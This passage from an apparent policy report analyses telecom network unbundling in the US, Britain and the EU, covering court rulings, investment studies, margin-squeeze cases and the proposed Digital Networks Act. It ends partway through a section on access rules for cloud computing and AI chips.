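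In 1996 the FCC read "impair" very broadly, requiring incumbents to rent out an element if going without it would raise a rival's costs or lower the quality of its service at all. In January 1999 the Supreme Court threw out the FCC's list of elements because the agency had refused to consider whether rivals could build an element or get it elsewhere, and had treated any extra cost as impairment. Justice Scalia gave the example of a company whose annual profit falls from 100 percent of its investment to 99 percent but can still provide its service. The Court said the FCC needed "some limiting standard" and left the agency to find one.

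The Commerce Department's telecommunications office, the NTIA, urged the FCC to put all seven elements back, and the FCC's second list, later in 1999, came close to doing so. To list an element, the FCC now required that going without it would "materially" diminish a rival's ability to compete. The FCC dropped operator services and directory assistance, along with switches for customers with four or more lines in the densest parts of the fifty largest metropolitan areas. It also added several new elements. In a separate order, the FCC introduced line sharing, which let a rival rent only the high frequencies of a copper loop to sell broadband while the incumbent kept carrying voice calls on the low ones.

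The FCC's pricing rules were in dispute at the same time. A federal appeals court struck them down in 1997, holding that the states, not the FCC, had authority over local rates, and struck down the TELRIC pricing method itself in 2000. The Supreme Court reversed both decisions. The second reversal, on 13 May 2002, settled the pricing method and seemed to be a decisive win for the entrants.

Eleven days after that win, on 24 May, the D.C. Circuit sent back the second list and struck down line sharing in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002). The judges had three main objections. The FCC had applied nearly every duty to the whole country, including cities where several rivals had already built the element. It had counted costs that newcomers face in any industry, such as buying equipment in small quantities, when it should have looked for signs that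 a second facility would be wasteful. And it had ordered line sharing without regard to cable companies, which had 54 percent of high-speed lines in June 2001, against 28 percent for the telephone companies' main broadband service.

The FCC's third attempt, the Triennial Review Order of August 2003, found impairment where a lack of access creates barriers "likely to make entry into a market uneconomic" (Federal Register 2003). The test was more demanding, and the FCC applied it unevenly. It exempted most new fibre to the home, partly to encourage companies to lay it, and began to phase out line sharing. But it kept switches for homes and small businesses on the list everywhere, because of hot cuts. Since conditions varied from place to place, it told the state commissions to make exceptions. A state had to end the duty in any market with three competitors using their own switches, or two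 companies offering switches wholesale.

In March 2004, the D.C. Circuit held in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* that the FCC could not let state commissions decide which elements rivals needed, because Congress had given that decision to the FCC. Without the state exceptions, only a blanket national rule remained, which the FCC had conceded it could not justify. The court also faulted the FCC for dismissing narrower remedies, such as having incumbents rent out the switch for 90 days while they saved up hot cuts to do in one batch. It let the fibre exemptions stand.

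The ruling took effect on 16 June 2004. The FCC warned that a $127 billion market was at risk and temporarily ordered incumbents to keep renting out switches. In December it adopted a replacement order, which came into force in March 2005 and ended the duty to rent out switches for serving homes and small businesses. Entrants had twelve months to move existing customers off rented switches, at the old rent plus one dollar a month, and could not sign up new customers on them, according to Converge Digest's *FCC Adopts New Network Unbundling Rules*. Incumbents still had to rent out loops in most places.

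### What eight years of litigation did to entrants

The first and second lists each lasted about two and a half years before a court rejected them, and the third lasted about seven months, while rental agreements typically ran for three or four years. An entrant deciding in 2001 whether to buy a switch could not know whether the incumbent would still have to rent switches to it in 2003, or at what price. This uncertainty made it harder to raise money for building and gave entrants a reason to prefer UNE-P, which required the least commitment.

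PowerNet, a small company that sold local service in 16 markets, planned to enter a few more states with UNE-P while preparing to offer telephone calls over broadband in early 2005, according to Channel Futures' *The Beginning of the End for UNE-P*. AT&T, by then a long-distance company and one of the biggest users of UNE-P, stopped seeking new residential customers in July 2004. CRN's *FCC Report* noted that the entrants' own trade association predicted line counts would start to fall, and they had started to fall by December.

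The fall shown in the table overstates how many customers had to change company. SBC bought AT&T in November 2005, and Verizon bought MCI in January 2006. Both buyers were large incumbents descended from Bell. The FCC counted only lines rented to unaffiliated carriers, so the mergers probably removed some lines from the count without any customers changing company. Other entrants kept renting lines under private agreements, at higher prices.

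Still, an entrant that lost the right to rent a switch could have bought one and kept renting the loop, which the law continued to guarantee. Between June 2004 and December 2007, UNE-P lost 11.6 million lines, and the rental of loops alone did not grow. If UNE-P had been a stage on the way to entrants building their own networks, some of those lines should have appeared in the column for loops without switching.

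Competition continued, with entrants serving 26.9 million lines in June 2003 and about 29 million in June 2007. The FCC found that the share of entrants' lines that ran over their own loops rose from about 24 percent in June 2003 to 41 percent in December 2007. Much of that increase came from cable companies, which already had a wire into most homes and did not need the telephone companies' loops. The growth is therefore hard to credit to either unbundling or its end.

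The loop was a bottleneck for everyone except the cable companies, but the switch was not. In the 2004 case, nobody seems to have suggested that switches were cheaper to run as a monopoly, or even that they involved large sunk costs. Entrants rented them because renting was cheap and hot cuts, the manual transfers of customers' lines to an entrant's own switch, were a nuisance. A regulator opening an AI layer would also have to distinguish what rivals cannot duplicate from what they would prefer to rent.

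### Did cheap rental discourage building?

The incumbents' main economic objection was that TELRIC let rivals share in successful investments without sharing in the failures. Suppose an incumbent can spend $100 million on new equipment that is equally likely to be worth $150 million or $50 million. On average it breaks even. If the law lets rivals rent the equipment at cost, the incumbent gets back only $100 million when the equipment succeeds. When it fails, nobody rents it and the incumbent is left with $50 million. The average falls to $75 million, so the incumbent does not build. To break even, it would need rents worth $150 million whenever the equipment succeeded.

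Jerry Hausman, an economist who also worked as a consultant to incumbents, argued that unbundling gives rivals a free option: the right to buy in later at a fixed price, without paying for that right. By the same logic, entrants have less reason to risk investing in their own equipment if they can rent the incumbent's. Hausman and Gregory Sidak argued against the FCC's rules in *A Consumer-Welfare Approach to the Mandatory Unbundling of Telecommunications Networks* (1999).

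The Supreme Court gave several answers to this objection. The FCC's 11.25 percent rate of return was only a starting point under TELRIC, and an incumbent that could prove an investment was risky could ask the state commission for a higher one. Loops made up nearly half the value of the network, and their technology had barely changed in decades, so they were unlikely to become obsolete suddenly. Rents also did not fall as soon as better technology appeared, because they stayed in force for the length of an agreement. These answers are convincing for copper wire that was already in the ground but less so for new fibre, as the FCC accepted when it exempted fibre to the home from unbundling in 2003.

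The Court also cited entrants' claim that they had invested $55 billion in new facilities between 1996 and 2000, and the more than $100 billion that incumbents had invested. The D.C. Circuit answered eleven days later that such totals showed "little or nothing about incentive effects", since nobody knew what the companies would have spent without unbundling. The D.C. Circuit's argument was stronger, because investors in those boom years would finance almost any network, and many of the entrants were bankrupt by 2002.

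Economists tried to fill the gap by comparing states, and their results tended to favor whoever had the most to gain. In a 2002 study for AT&T, Robert Willig and co-authors found that incumbents invested more in states with lower rents, which they took as evidence that competition spurred the investment. Robert Crandall, Allan Ingraham and Hal Singer found in 2004 that entrants' own lines grew faster relative to rented lines where rents were high compared with the cost of building. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns incumbents' spending and the second concerns entrants' choice between building and renting. Neither settles the matter, because a dense, growing state has cheap loops and attracts investment whatever its regulator does, and a statistical comparison can only partly correct for that.

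Line sharing offered a cleaner test because the FCC ended it across the whole country at about the same time. Thomas Hazlett and Anil Caliskan found in 2008 that subscriptions to the telephone companies' broadband service grew faster after the change than the earlier trend implied. That fits the free-option argument. But some of the acceleration would have happened anyway, because households were abandoning dial-up and the incumbents were cutting broadband prices to catch up with cable.

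Customers gained modestly. Nicholas Economides, Katja Seim and Brian Viard studied New York households' bills from 1999 to 2003, when AT&T and MCI were selling local service there, largely over rented lines. They estimated that the entrants' average customer gained the equivalent of $2.33 a month, about 6 percent of the bill. Most of the gain came from new kinds of calling plans and from having a different company to choose, and little came from lower prices.

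Low rents also undermined the subsidies built into state-regulated rates. Where a state held residential rates below cost, the incumbent covered the loss with profits from business customers, and entrants paying TELRIC rents could take those customers most easily. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged this problem in 2004, writing that in competitive markets an incumbent "can't be used as a piñata".

### Slow orders and the long-distance prize

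An incumbent that had to lease its network at a low price could still delay its rivals' orders. An entrant could not see inside the incumbent's ordering system and usually learned that an order had gone astray when the customer called to complain. The FCC treated the ordering system as a separate network element because of this non-price discrimination, since the right to lease a loop was of little use to a rival with no working way to order one.

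Congress had foreseen the problem and offered the Bell companies a reward for cooperating. The 1984 breakup of AT&T had barred them from selling long-distance service. Under section 271 of the Act, a Bell company could enter that market, one state at a time, once it showed the FCC that it was giving rivals proper access to its loops and other elements. Long distance was valuable enough that the companies took this requirement seriously. The FCC rejected early applications, granted its first approval in December 1999, for New York, and had granted the last by the end of 2003. During these years the companies built ordering systems and hot-cut procedures that they otherwise had little reason to build.

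The reward had two weaknesses. It influenced a Bell company mainly until the company received it. The FCC's findings in these proceedings also weakened its later case for unbundling, because it had repeatedly found that the Bell companies were carrying out hot cuts well enough. When it argued in 2003 that hot cuts were such an obstacle that rivals everywhere needed to rent switches, it had to explain that the companies might not cope with a much larger volume. The D.C. Circuit was doubtful.

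In late 1999, around the time of approval in New York, rivals complained that Verizon's local company was leaving many of their orders unfilled. The FCC and the state commission investigated, and in March 2000 Verizon agreed to pay $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to the rivals. It also had to report regularly on its performance, with further penalties if it fell short. The $13 million was small for a company with revenue of more than $60 billion that year, and the unfilled orders had made its new competitors look unreliable for a few months.

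The day after the FCC settlement, Curtis Trinko's law firm in New York, a customer of AT&T's local service, sued Verizon under antitrust law. It claimed that Verizon had deliberately filled rivals' orders badly to keep customers from leaving. Antitrust damages are tripled, so a class action could have cost Verizon far more than the regulators' penalties. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim in January 2004 in *Verizon v. Trinko*, the case that left the essential-facilities doctrine unsettled. Antitrust law rarely requires a company to deal with its competitors. The best-known exception involved a firm that ended a profitable arrangement it had entered voluntarily, whereas Verizon rented out its loops only once the 1996 Act required it to. The Act preserved existing antitrust law but created no new antitrust duties.

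The Court's second reason was that regulators were better placed than judges to act. A judge hearing an antitrust case would have to decide whether Verizon had processed thousands of technical orders fast enough, and then supervise the company from day to day. The FCC and the state commission already had the staff, the performance reports and the power to fine. A mistaken judgment against a company could also discourage it from investing.

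After *Trinko*, an entrant whose orders an incumbent had not filled had to rely on the FCC and the states. Seven weeks later, the D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's third attempt to define what incumbents had to rent to entrants.

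## Local loop unbundling in Britain and the European Union

The European Union ordered its telephone incumbents to rent out their loops nearly five years after the United States did. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted Regulation 2887/2000 in December 2000, and it took effect within weeks. It applied to companies with "significant market power", a status that national regulators in practice assigned to the former state monopolies. These companies had to publish a standard offer with prices, let rivals install equipment in their exchanges, and give rivals the same conditions and timescales as their own services. They could refuse a request only on objective grounds, such as technical feasibility or the integrity of the network.

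Rents had to be based on cost, but each national regulator decided how to measure it. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, describe the general principle as letting the incumbent recover its costs with a reasonable return on its capital. American commissions using TELRIC instead based rents on what an efficient modern network would cost.

The European list was also much shorter than the FCC's. It covered the copper loop, or only the loop's high frequencies, but not the switch, so an entrant could not use it to rent a working telephone line. Many national regulators separately required "bitstream" access, in which the incumbent runs the broadband equipment and the entrant sells the connection under its own brand.

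### The ladder of investment

The British economist Martin Cave gave European regulators a theory of how these duties worked together. In his account, an entrant starts by renting nearly everything, wins customers and learns the business, then replaces the rented parts with its own in stages.

| Rung | What the entrant rents | What it supplies itself | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | The finished service | Brand, billing and customer service | Price |
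| Bitstream | A broadband connection that the incumbent runs | The above, plus its own internet service | Price and packages |
| Unbundled loop | The copper wire | The above, plus equipment in the exchange | Speed as well |
| Own network | Nothing, or space in ducts | Everything | Everything |

Whether an entrant moves from bitstream to unbundled loops depends on how many customers it has and on the gap between the two rents. Suppose bitstream costs an entrant £14 per customer a month, while a loop costs £7 plus £1 for upkeep. The entrant must first equip the exchange, which Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2014), in *Unbundling the incumbent*, estimate at about £100,000, or £1,667 a month over five years. Each customer on a loop saves £6 a month, so the entrant needs about 278 customers to break even. If the regulator cuts the bitstream rent to £10, the entrant needs about 833, and at £16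 it needs about 208.

Cave's advice followed from this kind of arithmetic. A regulator should keep the rent for a low rung cheap at first, so that entrants can build a customer base, and then raise it, so that staying there becomes expensive. Marc Bourreau and Pinar Dogan showed that an incumbent free to set its own rents would do the opposite. It would charge a prohibitive rent while nobody could afford to build, and then lower the rent as technology made building cheaper, to persuade rivals to keep renting.

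The top rung, building a new network, is much harder to reach. If a network costs £500 for each home it passes and one home in three subscribes, it costs £1,500 per customer. Spreading that over 20 years and allowing a 10 percent annual return on half of it gives £12.50 a month before maintenance. An entrant that can rent a loop for £7 a month has no reason to build its own network unless that network can do something copper cannot.

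The evidence on whether entrants climbed the ladder matches these sums. Briglauer, Cambini and Grajek (2018) report in *Speeding Up the Internet* that tests partly confirm the theory on the lower rungs, where entrants moved from bitstream to unbundled loops. Entrants did not generally go on to build their own networks. The European Commission had treated the ladder as a guiding principle since 2002, but its 2016 review of telecoms law did not mention it.

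Grajek and Röller found that most EU governments also departed from the ladder's order, introducing unbundled loops before bitstream, so entrants there met a high rung first. Only Belgium and Spain introduced bitstream first, while France and Britain introduced both together.

France is a partial exception at the top of the ladder, where entrants build their own networks. The entrant Free began selling broadband over unbundled loops in 2002 and announced in 2006 that it would lay its own fibre. Another study that Briglauer and colleagues cite found that French towns with more entrants using unbundled loops also got more fibre.

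### Britain after 2005

British Telecom (BT), which the government privatised in 1984, owned a copper network that ran from 5,587 exchanges to 28 million homes and businesses. Its main rival in broadband was the cable company Virgin Media, whose network was laid in the 1990s to sell television and reached about half the country. No regulator required Virgin to let competitors use its network.

Unbundling started slowly. Five years after the EU regulation, only about one in fifty British broadband lines used an unbundled loop. Entrants complained that BT charged high prices and discriminated against them. Many had given up.

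Ofcom, the communications regulator, had the power to refer BT to the competition authority, which could have broken the company up. To avoid this, BT offered legally binding promises, known as undertakings, which Ofcom accepted in September 2005. BT put its local network into a separate unit called Openreach, which opened in January 2006 with its own management and brand. Openreach had to sell the same products to BT's retail business and to rivals, at the same prices and through the same ordering systems. Under this arrangement, which economists call functional separation, one company still owns everything, but the unit that runs the bottleneck has to treat the company's retail arm like any other customer.

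The rent also fell. BT charged about £105 a year for a fully unbundled loop in 2004, and Ofcom capped the charge at £81.69, or about £6.80 a month, from 2006. Nardotto and colleagues' figures on subscribers and market shares give the number of lines of each kind.

| End of year | Unbundled loops (millions) | Bitstream (millions) | BT's own retail (millions) | Cable (millions) | Exchanges with an entrant's equipment |
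|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 695 |
| 2007 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1,733 |
| 2009 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2,011 |

British entrants moved from bitstream access to unbundled loops. BT's own share of broadband customers stayed at about a quarter, while cable's share fell from 31 to 22 percent.

Entrants equipped only 36 percent of exchanges, but these served about 85 percent of the country's lines. The average exchange they entered had about 12,100 lines, and the average one they avoided had about 1,200. An entrant that signs up one line in ten spreads its £100,000 over roughly 1,200 customers in the larger exchange, or £82 each, and over 124 customers in the smaller one, or about £800 each.

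It is hard to say how much of this Openreach achieved, because the rent cut, the separation and a surge in demand for broadband came at almost the same time, and Nardotto and colleagues' data begin in December 2005, a month before Openreach opened. They estimate that in 2005 an exchange needed about 29,000 lines to support one entrant and 111,000 to support three. By the end of 2009 it needed about 11,000 and 29,000. Either equipment had become much cheaper or each line had become more valuable, and probably both.

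### What unbundling did for British customers

Ofcom gave Nardotto and colleagues the number of broadband lines that each type of operator had at every exchange, for 17 quarters from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009. Household income estimates were available only for England and Wales, so their main analysis used about 4,265 exchanges. They also obtained the results of a million speed tests that internet users ran in 2009.

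Nardotto and colleagues compared each exchange with itself before and after entry, subtracted the growth that all exchanges shared, and estimated that unbundling lowered the share of lines with broadband by one percentage point. A simple regression gives a 2.1-point increase, but this is misleading because entrants chose the big urban exchanges, where broadband sold well anyway.

When they let the effect vary over time instead of estimating an average, an entrant's arrival added about 2.5 points at the start of the period, and the gain shrank by 0.4 points each quarter. By these estimates, the effect reached zero in about a year and a half and was clearly negative by 2009.

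A temporary local boom might attract both subscribers and entrants, which would distort this result. A second method therefore predicted entry from the size of the exchange and its distance from the main network, which affect an entrant's costs but should not directly affect whether a household wants broadband. The estimated effect was a gain of 1.7 points at the end of 2007 and a loss of 4.2 points at the end of 2009. The two methods give different dates for the end of the benefit, but both show it fading as the market filled up. Unbundling brought some households online sooner, but broadband seemed to stop growing at about two-thirds of lines with or without entrants.

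The negative figure for 2009 is harder to explain. Nardotto and colleagues suggest that extra entrants may have congested some exchanges and put customers off. They also suggest that a 2008 change in wholesale prices, which made loops cheaper relative to bitstream, may have drawn in too many firms. One entrant, Orange, had operational problems with its loops and handed the service back to BT in 2010. Cable, by contrast, raised take-up by about two points throughout.

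The effect on speed was larger. After allowing for distance from the exchange, time of day and type of neighbourhood, unbundling entrants' connections were 18.6 percent faster than BT's. Bitstream entrants' connections were about 17 percent slower than BT's, although they ran on the same BT equipment. Among the unbundling entrants, O2 was 66 percent faster than BT and TalkTalk 22 percent faster, while Orange and Sky were only slightly faster.

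BT sold the same packages nationwide and did not speed up its own service where entrants had arrived. The improvement came from the entrants' equipment, and only their customers got it.

Rivals had alleged that BT deliberately slowed bitstream lines. Nardotto and colleagues don't settle whether it did, and coordination problems between two companies sharing a line could also explain the speed gap. But an entrant with its own equipment on the line no longer depended on BT to set the speed, so BT had much less scope for that kind of non-price discrimination.

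The speed results come from a single year, and the people who test their connections may not be typical customers. Nardotto and colleagues also had no price data, so they could not say whether customers were better off overall.

### What access duties did to investment

Grajek and Röller studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. They measured each operator's network by the value of its physical assets, adjusted for equipment prices. They measured regulation by how many of five rules a country had adopted: full unbundling, sharing of the loop's frequencies, unbundling of the loop's last stretch, bitstream, and separate accounts for the network business.

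A straightforward comparison found no significant link between the rules and investment. Grajek and Röller argued that regulation and investment affect each other. If regulators impose more rules where the incumbent has built more, strict rules and large networks will appear together even if the rules discourage building. To isolate the effect of the rules, they used factors that influence regulation but should not directly affect telecom investment, such as the rules in comparable countries and the manifestos of governing parties.

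With that correction, adopting half of the full set of rules, roughly what western European countries did between 1997 and 2002, reduced the incumbent's network by 47 percent in the long run. Entrants' combined networks grew by 96 percent, but from a much smaller base. In an average country, entrants gained €444 million in assets and the incumbent lost €1.1 billion. Grajek and Röller put the net loss for the EU at €16.4 billion, almost 23 percent of the infrastructure. Individual entrants also invested less where access was easier, a weakly significant result which suggests that more firms entered and each relied more on renting.

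These are very large effects to draw from 110 observations, and they depend on the correction. The countries that joined the EU in 2004 adopted most of their rules just before accession, and accession may have changed investment for reasons unrelated to unbundling. The index also measures only the rules on the books, not how well they were enforced. Grajek and Röller did test whether differences in loop rents changed the results and found that they did not.

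The study's other main finding was that regulators tended to open an incumbent's network further as it grew. Doubling the network was associated with about half of one additional rule in the short run. Growth in entrants' networks had no such effect.

This creates a commitment problem. Before a company builds, a regulator that wants new networks has an incentive to promise light rules. Once the cable is in the ground, the company cannot take it back, and the regulator can lower prices by letting rivals use it. A company that expects this will build less, even if the regulator's promise is sincere. Here the rule may change after the company has spent the money, whereas the American free-option argument concerned the rent an incumbent would receive under a known rule.

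Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent, paid for some of this work. Grajek and Röller's 2011 slides for *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* state that the company had "initiated and supported" the paper and that the opinions were the authors' own. The published article acknowledges its financial support. As with the American studies that AT&T and the incumbents paid for, the result suited the sponsor, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the study with other data.

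Briglauer and colleagues, including Grajek, did that for fibre. They counted the fibre lines that incumbents and cable companies had installed in 27 EU countries up to 2014, a more direct measure than the value of assets. They looked at two policies, the regulated rent for the old copper loop and the decision to extend access duties to new fibre.

In theory, a higher copper rent could raise or lower investment in fibre. It makes copper broadband more expensive for consumers, so more of them will consider paying extra for fibre. But it also makes the old network more profitable for the incumbent, which may then be slow to replace it. In the data, the first effect was larger. A 1 percent rise in the copper rent was associated with 8.4 to 10.6 percent more fibre lines from the incumbent. Incumbents had almost no fibre in the early years, so these large percentage increases amounted to few lines.

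Extending access duties to fibre largely eliminated the incumbents' incentive to build it. Cable companies, whose networks had no such duties, did not react to either policy. By the end of 2014 they had installed 43 percent of the EU's fibre lines, about the same share as the incumbents.

### Why the findings are compatible

| Study | What it compares | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
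| Nardotto and colleagues | British exchanges with and without entrants, under the same rules | Broadband take-up and speed | Earlier take-up; lasting gain in speed for entrants' customers |
| Grajek and Röller | 20 countries as their rules changed | Value of companies' physical networks | Incumbents invest much less; entrants together invest more |
| Briglauer and colleagues | 27 countries with different copper rents and fibre rules | Number of fibre lines | Incumbents build less fibre; cable unaffected |

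Every finding in the table could be true of a single region. Suppose that without unbundling, an incumbent would have spent £50 million upgrading the region and a single rival £20 million on its own network. With unbundling, the incumbent spends £30 million, and four entrants spend £6 million each on equipment in the exchanges. Total investment falls from £70 million to £54 million. The entrants together spend more than the single rival would have, though each spends less. Their customers also get faster broadband that year, because installing modern equipment on an old wire raises speed cheaply.

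The comparisons within Britain could not have detected the incumbent's missing £20 million of investment. BT faced the same rules and sold the same packages everywhere, so any investment it cancelled would have been missing from exchanges both with and without entrants. The studies across countries could detect missing investment, but not whether customers were getting better service from the existing network.

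Unbundling brought benefits early on but had drawbacks later, when the copper needed replacing. Whether customers gained overall depends on prices and on how much they valued fibre in the years they went without it. None of these studies measured the overall effect on customers.

### Margin squeeze

The ladder works only if an entrant on a low rung can earn enough to climb. An incumbent that sells both the loop and the finished service can prevent that without refusing to supply anyone. The figures in this example are per customer per month.

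| | Incumbent | Equally efficient entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Retail price | £24 | £24 |
| Cost of the loop | £9 (its actual cost) | £14 (the access price) |
| Equipment, marketing and billing | £12 | £12 |
| Profit or loss | £3 profit | £2 loss |

The entrant is as efficient as the incumbent but still loses money. To break even, it would have to run its side of the business for £10, a sixth less than the incumbent does. The usual legal test uses the same reasoning to determine whether the incumbent's own retail arm could make a profit if it had to pay the access price.

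If the access price in this example were the true cost of £9, the incumbent could squeeze rivals only by cutting its retail price below £21 and losing money itself. An access price that accurately reflects cost therefore removes most of the incentive to squeeze them. But regulators have to estimate costs, largely from the incumbent's own accounts, and they may set wholesale and retail prices in separate proceedings.

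For several years after 1998, Germany's Deutsche Telekom charged rivals more for a loop than it charged its own customers for a telephone line, so even the most efficient entrant could not have covered its costs from line rental. From 2002 the retail price was higher than the loop rent, but the gap was still too small to cover Deutsche Telekom's own retail costs. The European Commission fined the company €12.6 million in 2003.

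Deutsche Telekom argued in its defence that the German regulator had approved its prices. The EU's highest court rejected this in 2010. It held that approval did not make the gap between the company's wholesale and retail prices lawful, because the company could have raised its retail prices within the regulator's limits.

In 2007 the Commission fined Telefónica, the Spanish incumbent, almost €152 million for squeezing the margins of broadband rivals between 2001 and 2006. Those rivals bought regional or national wholesale connections, known as bitstream access. Telefónica too cited its national regulator in its defence, but the regulator had only capped the price for regional access, so the company could have charged less. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2014, eight years after the squeeze ended and too late to do much for any rival that had left the market.

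American law offers entrants less protection. In 2009 the Supreme Court held in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* that an incumbent with no antitrust duty to deal with its rivals cannot be liable for a squeeze if its retail price is not predatory. Two years later, in the Swedish case *TeliaSonera*, the EU's highest court held instead that a dominant firm may be liable even if no regulator has ordered it to supply. The same calculation applies to any fee a company charges its rivals, including WhatsApp's fee for rival AI assistants.

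### Late lines at Openreach

Nardotto and colleagues thought the 2005 separation had succeeded, and wrote in 2014 that nobody had made a discrimination claim against BT since. Soon afterwards, Ofcom found a serious problem with Openreach's conduct.

Openreach also installed high-speed lines for businesses, which rival telecom companies ordered for their customers. When it missed a deadline, it owed the rival compensation. The contract let it extend the deadline in certain circumstances by treating the rival as having agreed, a procedure called "deemed consent". Between January 2013 and December 2014, BT used the procedure improperly to reduce what it owed for late lines. In March 2017 Ofcom fined it £42 million, and BT agreed to compensate the companies affected, at an estimated cost of £300 million.

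This had the effect of non-price discrimination. Rivals paid the regulated price but got their lines late, and Openreach did not make the payments meant to deter delays. Ofcom's case concerned that compensation and did not require proof that BT's retail business got its lines faster. Verizon had no such separation when it left orders unfilled in New York in 1999, but Openreach's delays show that separation did not end the problem. Separation did produce a contract with deadlines and a record of who had missed them, which made it possible to prove the conduct.

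Ofcom had already concluded that BT still had an incentive to run Openreach for the benefit of BT's own retail business, especially when deciding what to build. In the month of the fine, BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, though BT continued to own it.

### EU access rules in 2026

The 2000 regulation is no longer in force. The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 now governs access and gives national regulators more discretion. They review their markets every five years, decide which ones need regulation, look for companies with significant market power, and choose obligations that fit the problems they find.

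On 21 January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Code with a Digital Networks Act, a single regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposal keeps the search for market power. Oxera's *Decoding the Digital Networks Act*, an analysis by an economics consultancy, sets out the order in which regulators would have to consider remedies:

1. Transparency and non-discrimination.
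2. Passive access, such as space in the incumbent's ducts for a rival's own cable.
3. A standard EU-wide access product, which the Commission would specify later.
4. Access to other specific parts of the network.
5. Separate accounts and price controls.

A regulator would have to justify each step down the list. The order favours entrants that build networks. Digging is the most expensive part of a new network, and an entrant that rents the duct avoids it. The entrant still has to supply its own cable and equipment, so it can offer a service the incumbent does not. Cheap wholesale service, the kind of access American entrants relied on, comes late in the list.

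The proposal also drops rules that let regulators impose functional separation and let companies volunteer it. JD Supra's *Digital Networks Act And CSA 2.0* describes these rules as little used or complex. If the Act passes in this form, EU regulators would lose an explicit power to create something like Openreach.

Oxera's main criticism is that the remedies do not cover discounts the incumbent offers to keep internet providers from moving to a new network. Where new companies have built their own networks, the incumbent may be more likely to offer these discounts than to charge too much for access. A provider might get a lower rent only if it keeps nearly all its customers on the incumbent's lines. The new network then has few customers and may fail, after which the incumbent can raise its price. A cap on the access price does not prevent this. Regulators in Britain and Ireland have proposed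 reviewing such offers before they take effect.

Companies' views of the proposed Digital Networks Act follow their market positions. Connect Europe's *Digital Networks Act*, a statement from the large operators' association, argues that the proposal keeps too much advance regulation and should rely more on competition law, applied after the event. VATM's *Digital Networks Act*, from the association of Deutsche Telekom's competitors, welcomes the decision to keep special rules for dominant companies. Smaller operators elsewhere have formed an alliance to defend regulated wholesale access, according to Telecompaper's *Altnets form DNA Europe lobby group to preserve wholesale network access*.

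The Act is not yet law. In June 2026 the member states had not finished their first reading, according to the Council's progress report (2026). Szczepanski (2026), in *Digital Networks Act*, reported that several of them objected to giving Brussels so much control. Michał Kobosko, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, presented his own version in October. Stecher (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, written for a technology-industry blog, complained that it would extend telecom duties to companies that had never had them.

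### When access duties worked

Unbundling the copper loop was the clearest success on either side of the Atlantic. Most rivals could not duplicate the loop, and it changed so little that a rule written in 2000 still made sense in 2010. Renting a loop to a rival takes nothing away from the incumbent's other customers. The American duty to rent out switches, which entrants could have bought, had little lasting effect after it ended.

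The same duty to rent out loops had different results in the United States and Britain. American entrants rented about 4.3 million loops without switching in 2007, a number that had barely changed in five years. Britain, with about a fifth of the population, had 4 million by the end of that year and 6.7 million two years later. American entrants could rent the loop and switch together at a low price, while British entrants saved money and could sell a better service by moving from bitstream to unbundled loops. The rent for the component a regulator wants entrants to use matters less than the gap between that rent and the rent for an easier option.

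Entrants also need to know that the rule will outlast their equipment, because one that spends £100,000 on an exchange needs several years to earn it back. In the United States, courts threw out three lists of elements in eight years. In Britain, the loop stayed available throughout, and the undertakings of 2005 ran for over a decade. Cave's proposal to raise rents over time would have needed the same stability, because an entrant will invest in more of its own network to avoid a future price only if it believes the regulator will keep to its timetable.

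Incumbents kept looking for ways around the duty to share their networks after the price was settled. Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica left rivals too little margin between wholesale and retail prices, while Verizon and Openreach fell behind on orders. The remedies that helped changed the incumbents' everyday incentives or operations. The Bell companies built working order systems while they were waiting for permission to sell long-distance service, and Openreach had to put BT's retail arm through the same systems as its rivals. The fines in the European cases came years later. A regulator that cannot inspect orders and delivery times has to rely on the incumbent to comply voluntarily.

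The duties worked least well for networks that companies had not yet built. Both the FCC's 2003 exemption of most fibre to the home and the European studies of investment suggest that a duty to share at cost, or the expectation of one, makes a risky new network less attractive to build. But if new networks are exempt, an incumbent can move customers from an open copper network to a closed fibre one. A regulator can ease this tradeoff by announcing the terms before construction starts and by limiting the duty to the part that rivals cannot duplicate, such as the duct. Neither approach works well if the facility needs replacing every few years, because companies are then always planning to rebuild most of the network.

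## Compute: cloud services and AI chips

Cloud data centres resemble the networks for which access duties worked least well, because their owners replace the chips every few years and keep building more. Lawmakers could open this layer in three ways. A switching rule helps customers leave one cloud for another, or use several at once. A capacity duty makes the owners of scarce chips rent a share of them to rivals. An open-interface rule lets software written for one company's chips run on another's. The EU has a switching rule, and British and EU authorities are pressing Amazon and Microsoft to go further. Neither Britain nor the EU has imposed a capacity duty or an open-interface rule for chips.

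### What ties a customer to its cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each have up to 40 percent of British spending on cloud services, and Google is a distant third, according to *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In 2025 the CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power, which it traced to data-transfer fees, poor compatibility between clouds and Microsoft's software licensing.

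Cloud providers usually let customers move data in for free but charge an "egress fee" to move it out. Suppose the fee is five cents a gigabyte. A large AI model takes up about two terabytes, so moving it costs $100. Moving a firm's 500 terabytes of video costs $25,000. If that firm also rents 100 AI chips at $3.50 an hour each, it spends about $255,000 a month on them, so the one-off fee will not keep it from leaving. The fee matters more to a firm that stores its data on one cloud and runs its model on another, because it pays each time it moves data between them.

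Rewriting software often costs more than moving data. An application on AWS may rely on Amazon's own database, login system and monitoring tools. Another cloud offers similar tools with different commands, so developers moving the application have to change its code and rebuild its access rules. Customers asked the CMA for complete, standardised documentation and a single control panel for several clouds.

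Discounts also make it harder for customers to switch providers. A customer that expects to spend $12 million over three years might commit to $10 million in return for lower prices. It can then move $2 million of work elsewhere, but it pays twice for anything beyond that. The CMA's investigation recommended action in three areas, but not on these discounts.

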